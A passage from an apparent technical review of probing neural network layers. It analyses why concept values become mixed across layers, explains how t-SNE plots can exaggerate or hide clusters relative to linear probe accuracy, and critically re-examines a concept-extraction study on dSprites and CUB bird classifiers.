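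This also resolves an apparent conflict with Bouwens, who found that logical reasoning becomes readable in earlier layers than other categories. Bouwens trained probes only to detect that a prompt was about logic, whereas Jin and colleagues trained theirs to predict the answer.

### Values that stay mixed

Neighbouring degrees of a concept are among the hardest values to separate. In the concreteness study, probes separated very abstract items from very concrete ones with high accuracy in shallow layers. Finer distinctions were harder. Across layers, they were easiest in the middle of the scale, harder at the concrete end and hardest at the abstract end. The researchers balanced the examples, so this order doesn't come from some values being rarer. Equal steps in human ratings need not correspond to equal distances in the activations, and the model may place abstract items closer together.

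Geometry explains why probes lose more accuracy on fine distinctions than on coarse ones in later layers. Suppose the two ends of a scale lie 6 standard deviations apart and two neighbouring degrees lie 1.5 apart. By the formula Φ(Δ/2), the best possible accuracies are 99.9% and 77%. If later layers reduce all distances by 30% relative to the scatter, these fall to 98% and 70%. Plotted across layers, accuracy would look like a plateau for the extremes and a peak in the middle layers for the neighbours, although both distances shrank by the same proportion.

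A ceiling effect of this kind could explain some, but not all, of the differences between Jin and colleagues' data sets. If Gemma 7B's accuracies are converted back into distances with the same formula, Δ shrinks from the best layer to the last by about 20% for sarcastic headlines, 37% for Counterfact, 58% for StrategyQA and 85% for Coinflip. Δ shrinks more for the two reasoning sets, StrategyQA and Coinflip, than for the others, so their decline needs a further explanation.

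Fine subtypes also score low, at least when one reads single numbers. Nalagatla and colleagues ranked their 175 concepts by score in Qwen 3.5-4B. The top group included physics, countries and electronics, which are sharply distinct from everything else. The bottom group contained subtypes such as birds, matters of degree such as sadness, and concepts that depend on context, such as greetings. The scores in this ranking are generally lower than the average the paper gives for the same model and layer, so only the order is worth using.

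Values with a low score here can still be separable. When Nalagatla and colleagues trained ordinary linear probes on all 175 concepts, the average AUC on held-out words was above 0.99, and a small nonlinear network did no better. A harder test used sign patterns to distinguish a concept's words from those of related concepts, such as animals from foods, and the average was 0.977. No single number separates birds well, but a hyperplane can do so by combining many weak differences. These results are for isolated words, and the same subtypes may overlap much more in running text.

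Among relations between words, synonyms and more general terms are the hardest values for probes to identify in Llama 3.1 8B, with best accuracies of 74% and 75%, compared with 98% for antonyms. The probes used the average of all token vectors, which makes word order hard to recover, and only order distinguishes "animal relates to dog" from "dog relates to animal". When the researchers reversed the pairs and swapped the labels, accuracy fell from 89% to 65% for more specific terms and from 88% to 81% for more general terms. The probes had evidently learned more about which words tend to occur in each role than about the direction of the relation.

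A linear probe can mix up a rare value with a common one even when the layer represents both equally well. For two Gaussian clouds with Δ = 2, the best hyperplane correctly classifies 84% of the inputs with each value if the values are equally common. If one value makes up only 5% of the inputs, the boundary that minimises errors moves towards the rare cloud and correctly classifies only 32% of its members, while overall accuracy rises from 84% to 96%. CommonClaim shows a mild version of this in Llama 2 7B, where F1 for the rarer label never exceeds 0.48 at the six depths although accuracy stays near 75%. Training the probe on equal numbers of each value removes this effect, so any remaining mixing is a property of the layer.

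### Lost, recoded or stored elsewhere

A late decline at one token can mean that the model has lost the value, that it now stores the value in a form a linear probe can't decode, or that the value is still decodable at another token. Layer profiles alone aren't enough to tell which is true. Jin and colleagues suggest nonlinear probes as future work, which would help distinguish the first two possibilities.

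Some of the prompts end by asking for the label, so the model's next token should depend on it. Others end with the statement itself or, in StrategyQA, with an invitation to think step by step. If late layers keep only the information used to predict the next token, concept values should stay more separable in the first group. The table compares the best accuracy among the six recorded depths with accuracy at the last layer, in percent.

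| Data set | Prompt ends by asking for the label | Llama 2 7B, best | Llama 2 7B, last | Gemma 7B, best | Gemma 7B, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Yes | 94.4 | 94.4 | 93.8 | 93.8 |
| STSA | Yes | 93.5 | 93.5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |
| HateEval | Yes | 83.1 | 83.1 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sarcasm | Yes | 92.2 | 89.5 | 91.3 | 86.2 |
| Coinflip | Yes | 91.5 | 81.5 | 88.0 | 57.0 |
| Cities | No | 99.7 | 99.3 | 100 | 95 |
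| Counterfact | No | 79.7 | 73.9 | 83.5 | 72.9 |
| StrategyQA | No | 74.0 | 67.0 | 73.3 | 60.4 |

Accuracy falls in both models on all three datasets whose prompts don't include a request for the label, though it barely falls on Cities in Llama 2 7B. Three of the five datasets whose prompts do include one keep nearly all their accuracy. Coinflip is the clearest exception, with the largest decline of all eight datasets even though its prompt includes a request for "Yes or No".

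The exception makes more sense if the models don't use the answer that the probe finds. Llama 3 8B Instruct got 51% of the Coinflip questions right, about the same as guessing. If the older models that Jin and colleagues probed are equally poor at it, their next token doesn't depend on the correct answer, and the last layers don't need to preserve that answer. In the other sets in this group, the decline is also larger where Llama 3 scored lower. It scored 94% on IMDb, 90% on STSA and 76% on HateEval, where the decline is at most 1.6 points, and 66% on Sarcasm, where it is 3 to 5. This comparison covers only five data sets, with difficulty measured on a different model, and it makes sense only if the probes used the last token or one near it. A direct test would give the same Coinflip questions to a model that answers them correctly and to one that doesn't.

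Late layers can hold a concept and the next token at the same time. Palit and colleagues replaced the MLPs of Gemma-2-2B with a sparse approximation to trace which features raise the toxicity score at layer 22 and which raise the probability of the next token. Removing the features that raised only the score cut it from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token, while removing those that raised only the token's probability always changed the token and left the score at 101.8. The two sets of features overlapped more for truthfulness at layer 14. Removing the features that raised only the truthfulness score lowered it from 41.9 to 29.8, while removing the shared features lowered it to 2.9 and changed the next token in 67% of cases. A value that relies on shared features seems more exposed to changes the model makes to prepare its output, though layer 14 is too early to show whether that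 happens.

To see whether training explains the middle peak, Skean and colleagues probed five vision transformers on ImageNet classes. Accuracy rose all the way to the last layer in four of them, which had been trained with labels, by matching altered versions of a picture, or by filling in hidden patches. Only AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch as a language model predicts tokens, peaked in the middle. They conclude that predicting the next element produces the middle peak, for both words and images. But AIM is a single model, and BERT's best layer for the text tasks also came before the last, even though BERT is trained to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one.

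## t-SNE plots as evidence of separability

A t-SNE plot coloured by concept value can show groups of one colour even when a linear probe cannot separate the values, and it can mix the colours even when a probe can separate them. Readers may therefore be wrong to take single-colour groups as a sign that the layer separates the values.

### How t-SNE draws a plot

In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) start by turning distances into probabilities. These work like the probabilities in the soft nearest neighbour loss, but with a separate width for each input. If xᵢ stands for the activations of input i, the probability of picking j as its neighbour is

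p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over all inputs except i. The width σᵢ determines how far the neighbourhood of i extends. Users choose a perplexity, usually between 5 and 50, and the program finds the width that gives each point that perplexity. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy of these probabilities in bits, and it works as a smooth count of neighbours. A point with equal probabilities for 30 others and zero for the rest has a perplexity of 30.

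The two points in a pair may have different widths, so the program combines their probabilities into one affinity,

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n,

where n is the number of inputs. It then gives every input a random position yᵢ near the centre of a plane and calculates affinities there with a different formula:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹,

with the sum over all pairs. This function has heavy tails, meaning that it falls much more slowly with distance than a Gaussian.

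The heavy tails in t-SNE compensate for the lack of room in a plane. Ten dimensions can hold 11 points that are all equally far apart, but a plane can hold only three. SNE, an older version of the method, used a Gaussian in the plane as well as in the original space. With that Gaussian, a pair with a hundredth of the affinity of two coinciding points would lie 2.1 units apart, while in t-SNE it lies 9.9 units apart. t-SNE therefore turns moderate distances into large ones, which opens gaps between groups.

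Finally, the program moves the points in small steps to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of affinities,

Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

Points that are too far apart in the plane attract each other, and points that are too close repel. These two errors affect the sum very differently. A pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.0001 adds 0.046, but a pair with p = 0.0001 and q = 0.01 adds almost nothing and matters only because it leaves less of q for other pairs. The plot therefore preserves close neighbours much better than large distances. In the first steps, the program also multiplies every pᵢⱼ by a constant such as 4. This "early exaggeration" pulls groups into tight clumps that can still move past one another.

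None of these steps uses concept labels. Van der Maaten and Hinton used the labels only to colour the points, so any group of one colour formed without them. The plots can preserve neighbourhoods very well. On 6,000 handwritten digits, a classifier that copied the label of the nearest image had an error rate of 5.75% using the 784 pixel values and 5.13% using positions in a plot from a variant of t-SNE.

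Principal component analysis (PCA) instead projects the activations onto the two perpendicular directions in which they vary most. Both coordinates of a PCA plot are linear functions of the activations, so if a straight line separates the colours in the plot, a hyperplane separates those points in the layer. Separation in a t-SNE plot does not prove this, but t-SNE can show groups that PCA hides. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) compares the methods on ten clusters at equal distances from one another, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each of ten dimensions. The cluster centres vary equally in nine directions and a PCA plot shows only two, so the clusters overlap in it, whereas t-SNE separates them. A linear probe could classify more than 99.8% of these points correctly. UMAP, a newer method, also arranges points by attraction and repulsion. It shared most of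 t-SNE's weaknesses in the experiments in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025), though a single added point disturbed it less.

### Plots at successive layers

Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, show what t-SNE plots can add to a layer profile. They plotted activations at 16 depths of a ResNet-50 that classifies Fashion-MNIST clothing images, and at several depths of a 15-layer VGG network that classifies CIFAR-10. To make the layers comparable, they reduced the activations to 50 dimensions with PCA, except for VGG's ten-dimensional output, and used the same random seed for every plot.

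On the clothing images, trousers already formed a separate group at layer 17 of 177. The three kinds of footwear started out connected. Sandals separated from the other two by layer 69, and sneakers and ankle boots separated from each other by layer 101. T-shirts, pullovers, dresses, coats and shirts stayed together until almost the last layer.

Bags showed the opposite trend. Up to layer 49 they formed two widely separated groups, one of purses with a handle well above the bag and the other of clutches and satchels. The groups had connected by about layer 91, and near the output they appeared to merge. Since both kinds have the same training label, the network seems to be discarding a value that isn't needed to predict the label.

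A second measurement showed less mixing than the t-SNE plots. Hoyt and Owen projected the activations onto the direction in which bags vary most and drew a histogram for the bag images. It had two humps by layer 27. At the last layer the humps were almost touching, but the images at the two ends still showed clearly different kinds of bag. So a single linear score still carried information about the type of bag after the groups had merged in the t-SNE plot. For sandals, the histograms had two humps in the middle layers, with flat and high-heeled sandals at the extremes, although t-SNE had never shown two groups. Nobody had labelled these subtypes, so neither result can be compared with probe accuracy.

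On CIFAR-10, Hoyt and Owen's probes nearly reached their final test accuracy by layer 30 of the VGG network, where the t-SNE groups were only starting to form and still overlapped heavily. The cat and dog groups stayed connected up to layer 56. As in Doimo's networks, much of the linear separability was present before the clusters formed.

The plot of the output, layer 60, could mislead in the opposite direction. It shows ten narrow, well-separated groups, but the network misclassifies 6.4% of the test images and 15% of the cats, and many of these misclassified images lie inside another class's group. The gaps partly reflect the network's confidence, even when it is wrong, so a reader has to look for stray colours inside the groups as well as space between them.

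### When clusters are certain to appear

Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE shows certain kinds of cluster. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that well-separated clusters shrink rapidly in the plot during the early exaggeration phase. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that clusters also end up separated in the plot if they are roughly spherical and far enough apart in the original data.

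Their conditions are strict. Each cluster must have a squared distance b such that every point has at least 51% of its cluster within squared distance b, and no two points have a squared distance much smaller than b. Squared distances between points in different clusters must be at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of the two clusters' b values, where n is the number of points and γ is a constant that also controls how unequal the distances within a cluster may be. With γ = 1 and 10,000 points, the clusters must be about 3.2 times as far apart as typical neighbours within them. The number of clusters must also be much smaller than the fifth root of n, which is only 6.3 for 10,000 points.

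Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked these conditions on seven data sets with known clusters, two of them synthetic. No data set met both the shape and distance conditions for any γ they tried. Linderman and Steinerberger's condition on affinities also failed, even on the digit images from their own paper. None of the seven data sets came from the layers of a network. The last layer of a classifier close to neural collapse probably comes nearer to meeting the conditions than a middle layer does, so the guarantees are least useful for middle layers, where a plot would be most informative.

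The proofs also stop at the end of early exaggeration, and they assume a multiplier that grows with the number of points, while common software uses 12. In Li and Mossel's numerical examples, the plot at the end of early exaggeration differed considerably from the final one. They instead studied the plot with the lowest possible loss and found that it can be useless. If all points in a layer are equally far apart, all their affinities are equal. More than three points in a plane can't be equally far apart unless they coincide, so the best plot puts every point in the same spot. Li and Mossel prove that nearly the same happens for random points on a high-dimensional sphere if all the widths σᵢ are equal. Practical programs choose separate widths and usually stop at a local minimum, which may be why their plots look better than the theory suggests.

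### The same plot from strong and weak clusters

Even when a t-SNE plot shows clusters, it doesn't show how strongly the layer separates them. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any data set with clusters, there is another with arbitrarily weak clusters and the same set of possible t-SNE plots.

Adding a constant C to every squared distance does not change a t-SNE plot. In the formula for p(j|i), it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels, so the affinities and the perplexity stay the same.

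For example, suppose points are 1 unit apart within a cluster and 3 units apart between clusters. The squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 99 to each makes them 100 and 108, so the distances become 10 and 10.4. After this change, t-SNE would still draw the same two groups, but the silhouette score would drop from 0.67 to 0.04. This score compares a point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, and a perfect score is 1.

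This undermines claims about clusters far more than claims about linear separability. Moving every point a distance of √(C/2) along its own new axis, at right angles to all the others, produces the shift. The original coordinates don't change, so any hyperplane that separated the values still separates them, with the same gap. Independent noise in many directions has a similar effect, because it adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues drew samples from two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension grew, the distances became almost equal, but the plots hardly changed. They acknowledge that ignoring such noise may be useful, and it is useful for someone looking for separable values.

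t-SNE is unstable when all the distances between points are nearly equal, because the small remaining differences determine the entire plot. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points, changed the distances by no more than about 1%, and got strikingly different plots. When a layer's activations are nearly equidistant, a dramatic change in the plot from one layer to the next may reflect a tiny change in the activations.

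t-SNE plots can also show clusters that the data doesn't contain. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, Distill, 2016) plots 500 points drawn from a single Gaussian in 100 dimensions, and at a perplexity of 2 they appear to form distinct clusters. Colouring the points by concept value reduces the risk of being misled, since clusters that come from noise are unlikely to match those values unless there are very few points.

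### Clusters that the plot hides

Adding a single point to a dataset can hide its clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated clearly. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the plot no longer showed two groups.

In 2,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, two points of a cloud lie about √4,000 ≈ 63 units apart, but each lies only about √2,000 ≈ 45 units from the centre. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of most of the others. At a perplexity of 30, the entropy formula implies that it would account for about half of each point's affinity. A PCA plot of the same data hardly changed, and the accuracy of the best hyperplane can change by at most a quarter of a percentage point, since only one point in 401 is new.

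Added points can also distort t-SNE plots of real activations. Bergam and colleagues used a language model, RoBERTa, to turn 2,225 news articles on five topics into vectors. Adding 220 specially placed points halved the silhouette score of the original articles in the t-SNE plot, while adding 1,100 distant outliers did not cause a similar drop. t-SNE placed the outliers within the existing groups, so it is also a poor way to find unusual inputs.

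Yang, Chen and Corander found that t-SNE hid clusters in unaltered data. Their five datasets include sensor readings from a space shuttle, radar profiles of forests and measurements of single cells. In each dataset, most of the strong affinities were between points in the same cluster, but the t-SNE plot showed a diamond full of small fragments, a ball or a tangle.

They then tried to repair the plots for the three smallest datasets. Perplexities from 10 to 150 and different heavy-tailed functions didn't help. Better optimisation programs usually reached a lower loss without revealing the clusters, whereas a different method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, showed them clearly in plots with a higher t-SNE loss. This is good evidence that the problem is the loss. However, the fragments are perhaps unsurprising, because the range of perplexities was narrow for such large datasets. Even 150 neighbours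 are only 0.3% of the shuttle data's 58,000 points.

### Sentence traits in BERT and GPT-2

*Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes* (Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar, 2022) compares t-SNE plots with probes for the three sentence traits in its title. It covers GPT-2, BERT and multilingual BERT, each with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. The ambiguity data were 461 image captions with ambiguous verbs and 461 random captions. The complexity data were English and Italian newspaper sentences, divided at the average human rating. The grammaticality data came from CoLA, a set of sentences that people had judged acceptable or not, and BLiMP, which has 67 sets of sentence pairs where the two sentences differ by one error.

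Their probe had a hidden layer of 100 units, so it was not linear. Its input was BERT's vector for the special sentence token, BERT's pooled output, or a combination of all the token vectors. As a baseline, they trained a classifier on TF-IDF features, which record how often each word occurs in a sentence and give rare words more weight.

Probes for ambiguity on multilingual BERT scored above 50% throughout, but this is weak evidence that the model represents ambiguity, because the word-frequency baseline did about as well. In one case it did better, scoring 66% against 58% for the probe on the sentence token at layer 1. Words such as "man" and "woman" helped to identify unambiguous captions. The evidence for complexity looked stronger, since the probes beat the baseline at almost every layer. But the complex English sentences averaged 25 words and the simple ones 14, and Bhattacharya and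 colleagues acknowledge that the models might encode only length.

Many of the BLiMP tests were unsuitable because a baseline using only word frequencies nearly solved them. The baseline failed on seven of the 26 syntax tests. On those seven, accuracy rose steeply from the second or third layer in BERT but not in GPT-2.

Accuracy on BLiMP's tests of word forms and of the link between syntax and meaning fell in the upper layers of both models. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that the features are concentrated in certain layers and "are lost in the upper layers". The decline fits the peaks that Skean and colleagues found in middle layers. Since the probe was nonlinear, the decline is unlikely to mean that the upper layers just encode the features in a simple nonlinear way. It is less certain that the information is gone. On one test of agreement, accuracy at the sentence token dropped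 suddenly at layer 5, where the vectors were also unusually short. Bhattacharya and colleagues suspect that the short vectors made the probe harder to train.

In several t-SNE plots of these vectors, the two colours were thoroughly mixed even though the probe was accurate, which can easily happen when the vectors have many dimensions. One plot had two clear groups that didn't correspond to the two values at all.

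They also showed how to produce a convincing plot by selecting which data to include. Their procedure finds the two most distant sentences with different labels. For each label, it keeps the sentences closest to the one of these two with that label, or furthest from the other, until half the data remains. On the ambiguity vectors with 58% accuracy, this turned a plot without visible groups into one with groups that matched the labels. Random selection would not have had this effect.

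### Clear clusters with an inaccurate probe

Bhattacharya and colleagues claim that, with proper training, clear clusters and low accuracy can't occur together. They reason that classes that form clusters are linearly separable. This is true if each class is one cluster, compact enough that any two points in the same class are closer together than any two points in different classes.

To see why, suppose that the convex hulls of classes A and B shared a point p. Then p is a weighted average of points in A and also of points in B. With those weights, the average squared distance between the two classes equals the average squared distance from A's points to p plus the average squared distance from B's points to p. Each term is half the average squared distance between two points of the same class, so their sum can't exceed the largest squared distance within a class. But every squared distance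 between the classes is larger than that, so p can't exist.

The claim fails when a value has more than one cluster. If four tight clusters of equal size sit at the corners of a square, and diagonally opposite corners share a colour, as in XOR, a t-SNE plot should show four clean groups, each in one colour, but no linear classifier can exceed 75% accuracy. A probe with a hidden layer, like the one in the study, could separate the colours, but the reason given for the claim is linear separability, which doesn't hold here.

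The plot wouldn't show whether the layer has this problem. If one of the four clusters lay well outside the plane of the other three, a linear probe could reach 100% accuracy, but the t-SNE plot would still show four groups in much the same way.

A t-SNE plot can also show a distinct group for each value when no hyperplane separates the values well. Wattenberg and colleagues plotted two Gaussian clouds in 50 dimensions with the same centre, one of them 50 times as wide as the other. At a perplexity of 30, the narrow cloud appeared as a distinct group inside the wide one. If each cloud represents one value and both values are equally common, the best hyperplane classifies only about 74% of the points correctly, because it can put the narrow cloud on one side but cuts the wide one almost in half.

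### Reading and reporting the plots

The table lists the four possible combinations of plot and linear probe.

| Do groups in the plot match the values? | Is the probe accurate on held-out inputs? | Likely explanation | Useful next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The values are linearly separable, and close neighbours tend to share a value | Compare with word frequencies or another surface cue |
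| Yes | No | A value has several clusters, one value surrounds another, someone selected the points, or the probe is badly fitted | Label each cluster separately, or try a nonlinear probe |
| No | Yes | The values are separable, but they affect distances little or t-SNE has hidden the clusters | Draw a histogram of the probe's scores |
| No | No | The values are mixed for a linear probe at this layer, or the data or fit is poor | Try a nonlinear probe, another layer or another token |

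For plots across layers, the evidence supports a few rules:

- Train the probe first, and print its held-out accuracy and a baseline beside each plot.
- Plot every input or a random sample, and state which.
- Keep the inputs, the choice of token, the perplexity, the random seed and the number of PCA dimensions the same at every layer. Check that the probe still works after the PCA step, which can remove a faint value before t-SNE starts.
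- Show several perplexities and several runs, and let each run continue until the picture is stable. Wattenberg and colleagues obtained different shapes from repeated runs on a simple knot at a perplexity of 2, but matching ones at 50.
- Don't compare the sizes of groups or the gaps between them. In the same article, a cluster with ten times the spread of another looked about the same size.
- Add a histogram of the probe's score, w·h + b, for held-out inputs of each value. Unlike a t-SNE plot, it shows the overlap along the direction that the probe uses, and readers can count the errors on either side of zero.

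## A case study: concept values in shape and bird classifiers

In *Now You See Me (CME)*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on the layers of three networks and drew t-SNE plots of the same layers. Two of the networks classify shapes from dSprites, where every concept label is exact. The third classifies photographs of birds. In this network, some concept values stay mixed even in the last layers, and the concept labels for the photographs are open to doubt.

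### A separate layer for each concept

Concept-based model extraction (CME) is a method for replacing a trained network with two simple steps. The first reads concept values from the network's activations, and the second predicts the network's answer from those values alone. Fidelity is the share of held-out inputs on which the replacement and the network give the same answer.

For the first step, Kazhdan and colleagues train a classifier for every concept i at every layer l and keep the layer with the lowest error:

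l(i) = the layer l that minimises error(i, l).

One concept might therefore come from the last layer and another from the first. This suits networks where different concepts are easiest to read at different depths. But the rule keeps only the best point of each layer profile, so it can't show whether a value became mixed again in later layers. Kazhdan and colleagues also don't say which images they used to choose the layers, although they calculated the final scores on held-out images.

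### Shape and scale in dSprites

Keeping every second position along each axis and every fifth orientation reduced dSprites to 3 × 6 × 8 × 16 × 16 = 36,864 images. Two networks were trained on these images, each with three convolutional layers and two dense (fully connected) layers. The first classifies images by shape, and the second by the combination of shape and scale, which gives 18 classes. Both classified every held-out image correctly.

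CME received concept labels for only 100 images, yet its fidelity was 100% for the first network and 99.3% for the second. In the t-SNE plots of the second network, the three shapes form separate clusters in the dense layers, and the six scales also separate better in deeper layers.

The classifiers in this part of the study used label spreading instead of linear probes. Label spreading links images with similar activations and passes labels along the links until every image has one. Its success depends on the activations forming clusters, so its scores don't measure linear separability.

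A network trained on 18 classes probably gathers the images of each class into a tight cluster, in which case one labelled image per cluster is almost enough. A random choice of 100 images misses at least one of the 18 classes only about 6% of the time. The high fidelity is therefore expected once the networks have learned their tasks. In the first task the concept is the class label itself, and in the second each concept value is a group of whole classes, which neural collapse makes easy to separate.

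CME scored low on concepts that the tasks didn't require. Kazhdan and colleagues count this as a success, since the networks didn't need to learn them. But a low score means that label spreading failed even at the best layer. A linear probe could probably read position from an early layer, as it can from the pixels. With 100 labels and 16 positions, label spreading had only about six examples per position, and these varied in shape, scale and orientation. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the networks had discarded these values.

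The comparison with Net2Vec, an earlier method, is also hard to interpret. Net2Vec fits a yes/no logistic regression for each value and picks the most likely value. Its replacement for the shape network was right 24.5% of the time, although always naming the same shape would score about 33%. On the harder task with 18 classes it scored 38.3%, which requires getting the shape right at least that often. With thousands of images, a score below chance seems more likely to come from a mistake in the fit or the set-up than from bad luck. Net2Vec also used only convolutional layers and averaged the activations over all positions in the image, whereas CME could use the dense layers. The large difference between the methods therefore doesn't show that yes/no classifiers caused Net2Vec's low scores.

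### Linear probes on birds

The bird photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, usually called CUB. It has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 312 yes/no labels for attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Kazhdan and colleagues used 112 of these attributes as concepts. Their network was an Inception-v3 that classified the species correctly in 82.7% of held-out photographs. For the birds, their concept classifiers were linear probes, fitted by logistic regression on 15 labelled photographs per species, or 3,000 in total.

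For comparison, Kazhdan and colleagues used a concept bottleneck model, a type of network described in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). One layer has a single unit for each concept, and training pushes each unit towards its concept's value. The network then predicts the species from those units alone. Kazhdan and colleagues chose a version that trains the concept units first and the species classifier afterwards.

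The table gives their results in percent. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the concepts correctly marked present, FP those wrongly marked present and FN those wrongly marked absent. F1 leaves out concepts correctly marked absent, which are easy to get right because most concepts are absent from most species.

| Model | Concept F1 | Fidelity to the bird network | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
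| CME | 86.3 | 74.4 | 70.8 |
| Net2Vec | 85.9 | 73.8 | 69.8 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 92 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

Net2Vec used the last inception block, the final convolutional stage, for all 112 concepts and did almost as well as CME, so choosing a separate layer for each concept gained very little here. Which layer is used for all the concepts may matter more. Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to a fully connected layer of an ordinary bird classifier and got an F1 of only 77%. That layer had 112 units, too few for the mean activations of 200 species to be affinely independent, while the last inception block has 2,048 channels.

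### How the mistakes are distributed

An average over concepts doesn't show whether the mistakes fall on the same images. Suppose that probes for shape and scale are each right 90% of the time. If they fail on the same images, both values are right for 90% of images, but if they fail on different ones, both are right for only 80%. Kazhdan and colleagues therefore introduced the misprediction-overlap score,

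MPO(m) = the share of test images with at least m wrong concept values.

For CME, MPO(4) was 0.25, so a quarter of the test photographs had four or more wrong values out of 112.

That is fewer than one would expect from the total number of mistakes. Koh and colleagues report that this type of bottleneck model gets 3.4% of concept values wrong, or 3.8 per photograph on average. If those mistakes were independent, 53% of photographs would have at least four. CME makes more mistakes, so its share would be even higher if they were independent. Its mistakes must therefore be concentrated in a minority of photographs. This would happen if the probes often confused one species with another and got many concepts wrong at once.

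### One set of labels per species

The labeling method encourages this kind of mistake. One non-expert crowdworker annotated each photograph, and workers could disagree about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were marked as having black wings, every crow received that label. They then kept only the concepts present in at least ten species, which reduced the number of concepts from 312 to 112. Kazhdan and colleagues used the same procedure.

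Voting corrects independent mistakes well. The training set has about 30 photographs per species, and if each annotation had a 20% chance of being wrong, the vote would be wrong in at most about one in 4,000 cases. But voting also removes real differences between photographs. Koh and colleagues acknowledge exceptions for hidden parts and for differences between sexes and ages. If a photograph shows only a bird's head, its label still describes the tail, and a probe could get that label right by recognising the species from the head.

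Each concept now divides the 200 species into two groups, so looking up the labels of the network's predicted species gives a prediction for all 112 values. The network predicts the right species in 82.7% of photographs, so this method would get any values wrong in at most 17.3%. CME got four or more values wrong in 25% of photographs, including at least about 8% where the network predicted the right species, so species errors can't explain this part of the mixing.

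The same labels account for Kazhdan and colleagues' most striking result, a logistic regression that predicted the species from the true concept values with 96.4% accuracy. The 32 concepts with the largest weights were enough for more than 96%. But because these values never vary within a species, meaningless concepts could do just as well. Eight yes/no values can already distinguish 256 species. If one assigned 32 such values to each of the 200 species by coin toss, the chance that at least two species would share all 32 values would be about one in 200,000.

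A linear classifier can even be perfect if every species has its own code c. Give species i the score

2cᵢ·x − ‖cᵢ‖²,

which is highest for the code closest to the input x. The missing 3.6% must come from species with identical codes or from an imperfect fit. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, reached 99.8% by correcting every concept value in their bottleneck model, so identical codes can explain little of it.

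Labels for individual photographs are far less informative about the species. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of classifier on the original annotations for the same 112 concepts, and the best identified only 37.5% of the species correctly.

### Are the concepts learnable?

In the bird experiment, Kazhdan and colleagues treat the bottleneck model as an upper bound on what a network can learn about these concepts. Its accuracy is only 75.7%, so they conclude that the ordinary network must use other information to reach 82.7%. Giving the bottleneck model the true concept values raises its accuracy to about 96%, so they also conclude that the necessary concept information is "not learnable from the data".

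The first conclusion is probably right, but fidelity is poor evidence for it. The replacement could also disagree with the network because the probes give wrong values for concepts that the network does use. CME uses the network's own activations, yet it agrees with the network less often than the separately trained bottleneck model does. The result from Saralajew and colleagues is better evidence. If the annotations for each photograph support only 37.5% accuracy, a network with 82.7% accuracy is probably using details that the annotations leave out, such as exact shades and proportions. Saralajew and colleagues caution that 37.5% is not a strict limit, because the annotations contain mistakes and a network may detect finer gradations than yes or no.

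The second conclusion doesn't hold for the labels in the study. The ordinary network learned to predict species from the same training photographs, and looking up the labels of the predicted species gets all 112 values right in 82.7% of photographs. Other bottleneck models also exceed the supposed upper bound. When Koh and colleagues trained the concept units and the species classifier together, accuracy was 80.1%. Park and colleagues changed only the training method, choosing one that favours solutions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. Species accuracy rose from 74.3% to 79.0% and concept accuracy from 96.5% to 97.2%.

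The probes were also trained on less data than the bottleneck model, using 3,000 photographs, or about half of those available for training. If CME represented the last inception block as 2,048 averages, Cover's threshold would be 4,098 points, well above 3,000. Overfitting may therefore explain part of the gap between the F1 scores of 86% and 92%.

The claim that concepts are "not learnable" is more plausible when they are labeled as they appear in each photograph. Saralajew and colleagues trained a standard bottleneck model on the original annotations, and its concept predictions had an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.89 when they used one set of labels per species. Some of that difference must come from the crowdworkers' mistakes, which no network can predict.

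### Reading the species instead of the part

Saralajew and colleagues also measured how often a species' labels match the annotations of its photographs. They agree on about 82% of values, or 84% among the 55% of annotations that workers were most certain about. These figures overstate the match because both sets mark most concepts absent and would often agree by chance. In about 65% of the disagreements, the worker saw a concept that the species label calls absent. Hidden parts mostly cause the opposite disagreement, in which the worker misses a concept that the label calls present, so they account for a smaller share.

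A model that repeated each photograph's annotation would thus score about 82% against the species labels. Bottleneck models score about 95%, probably because they predict what is typical of the species, whether or not it is visible.

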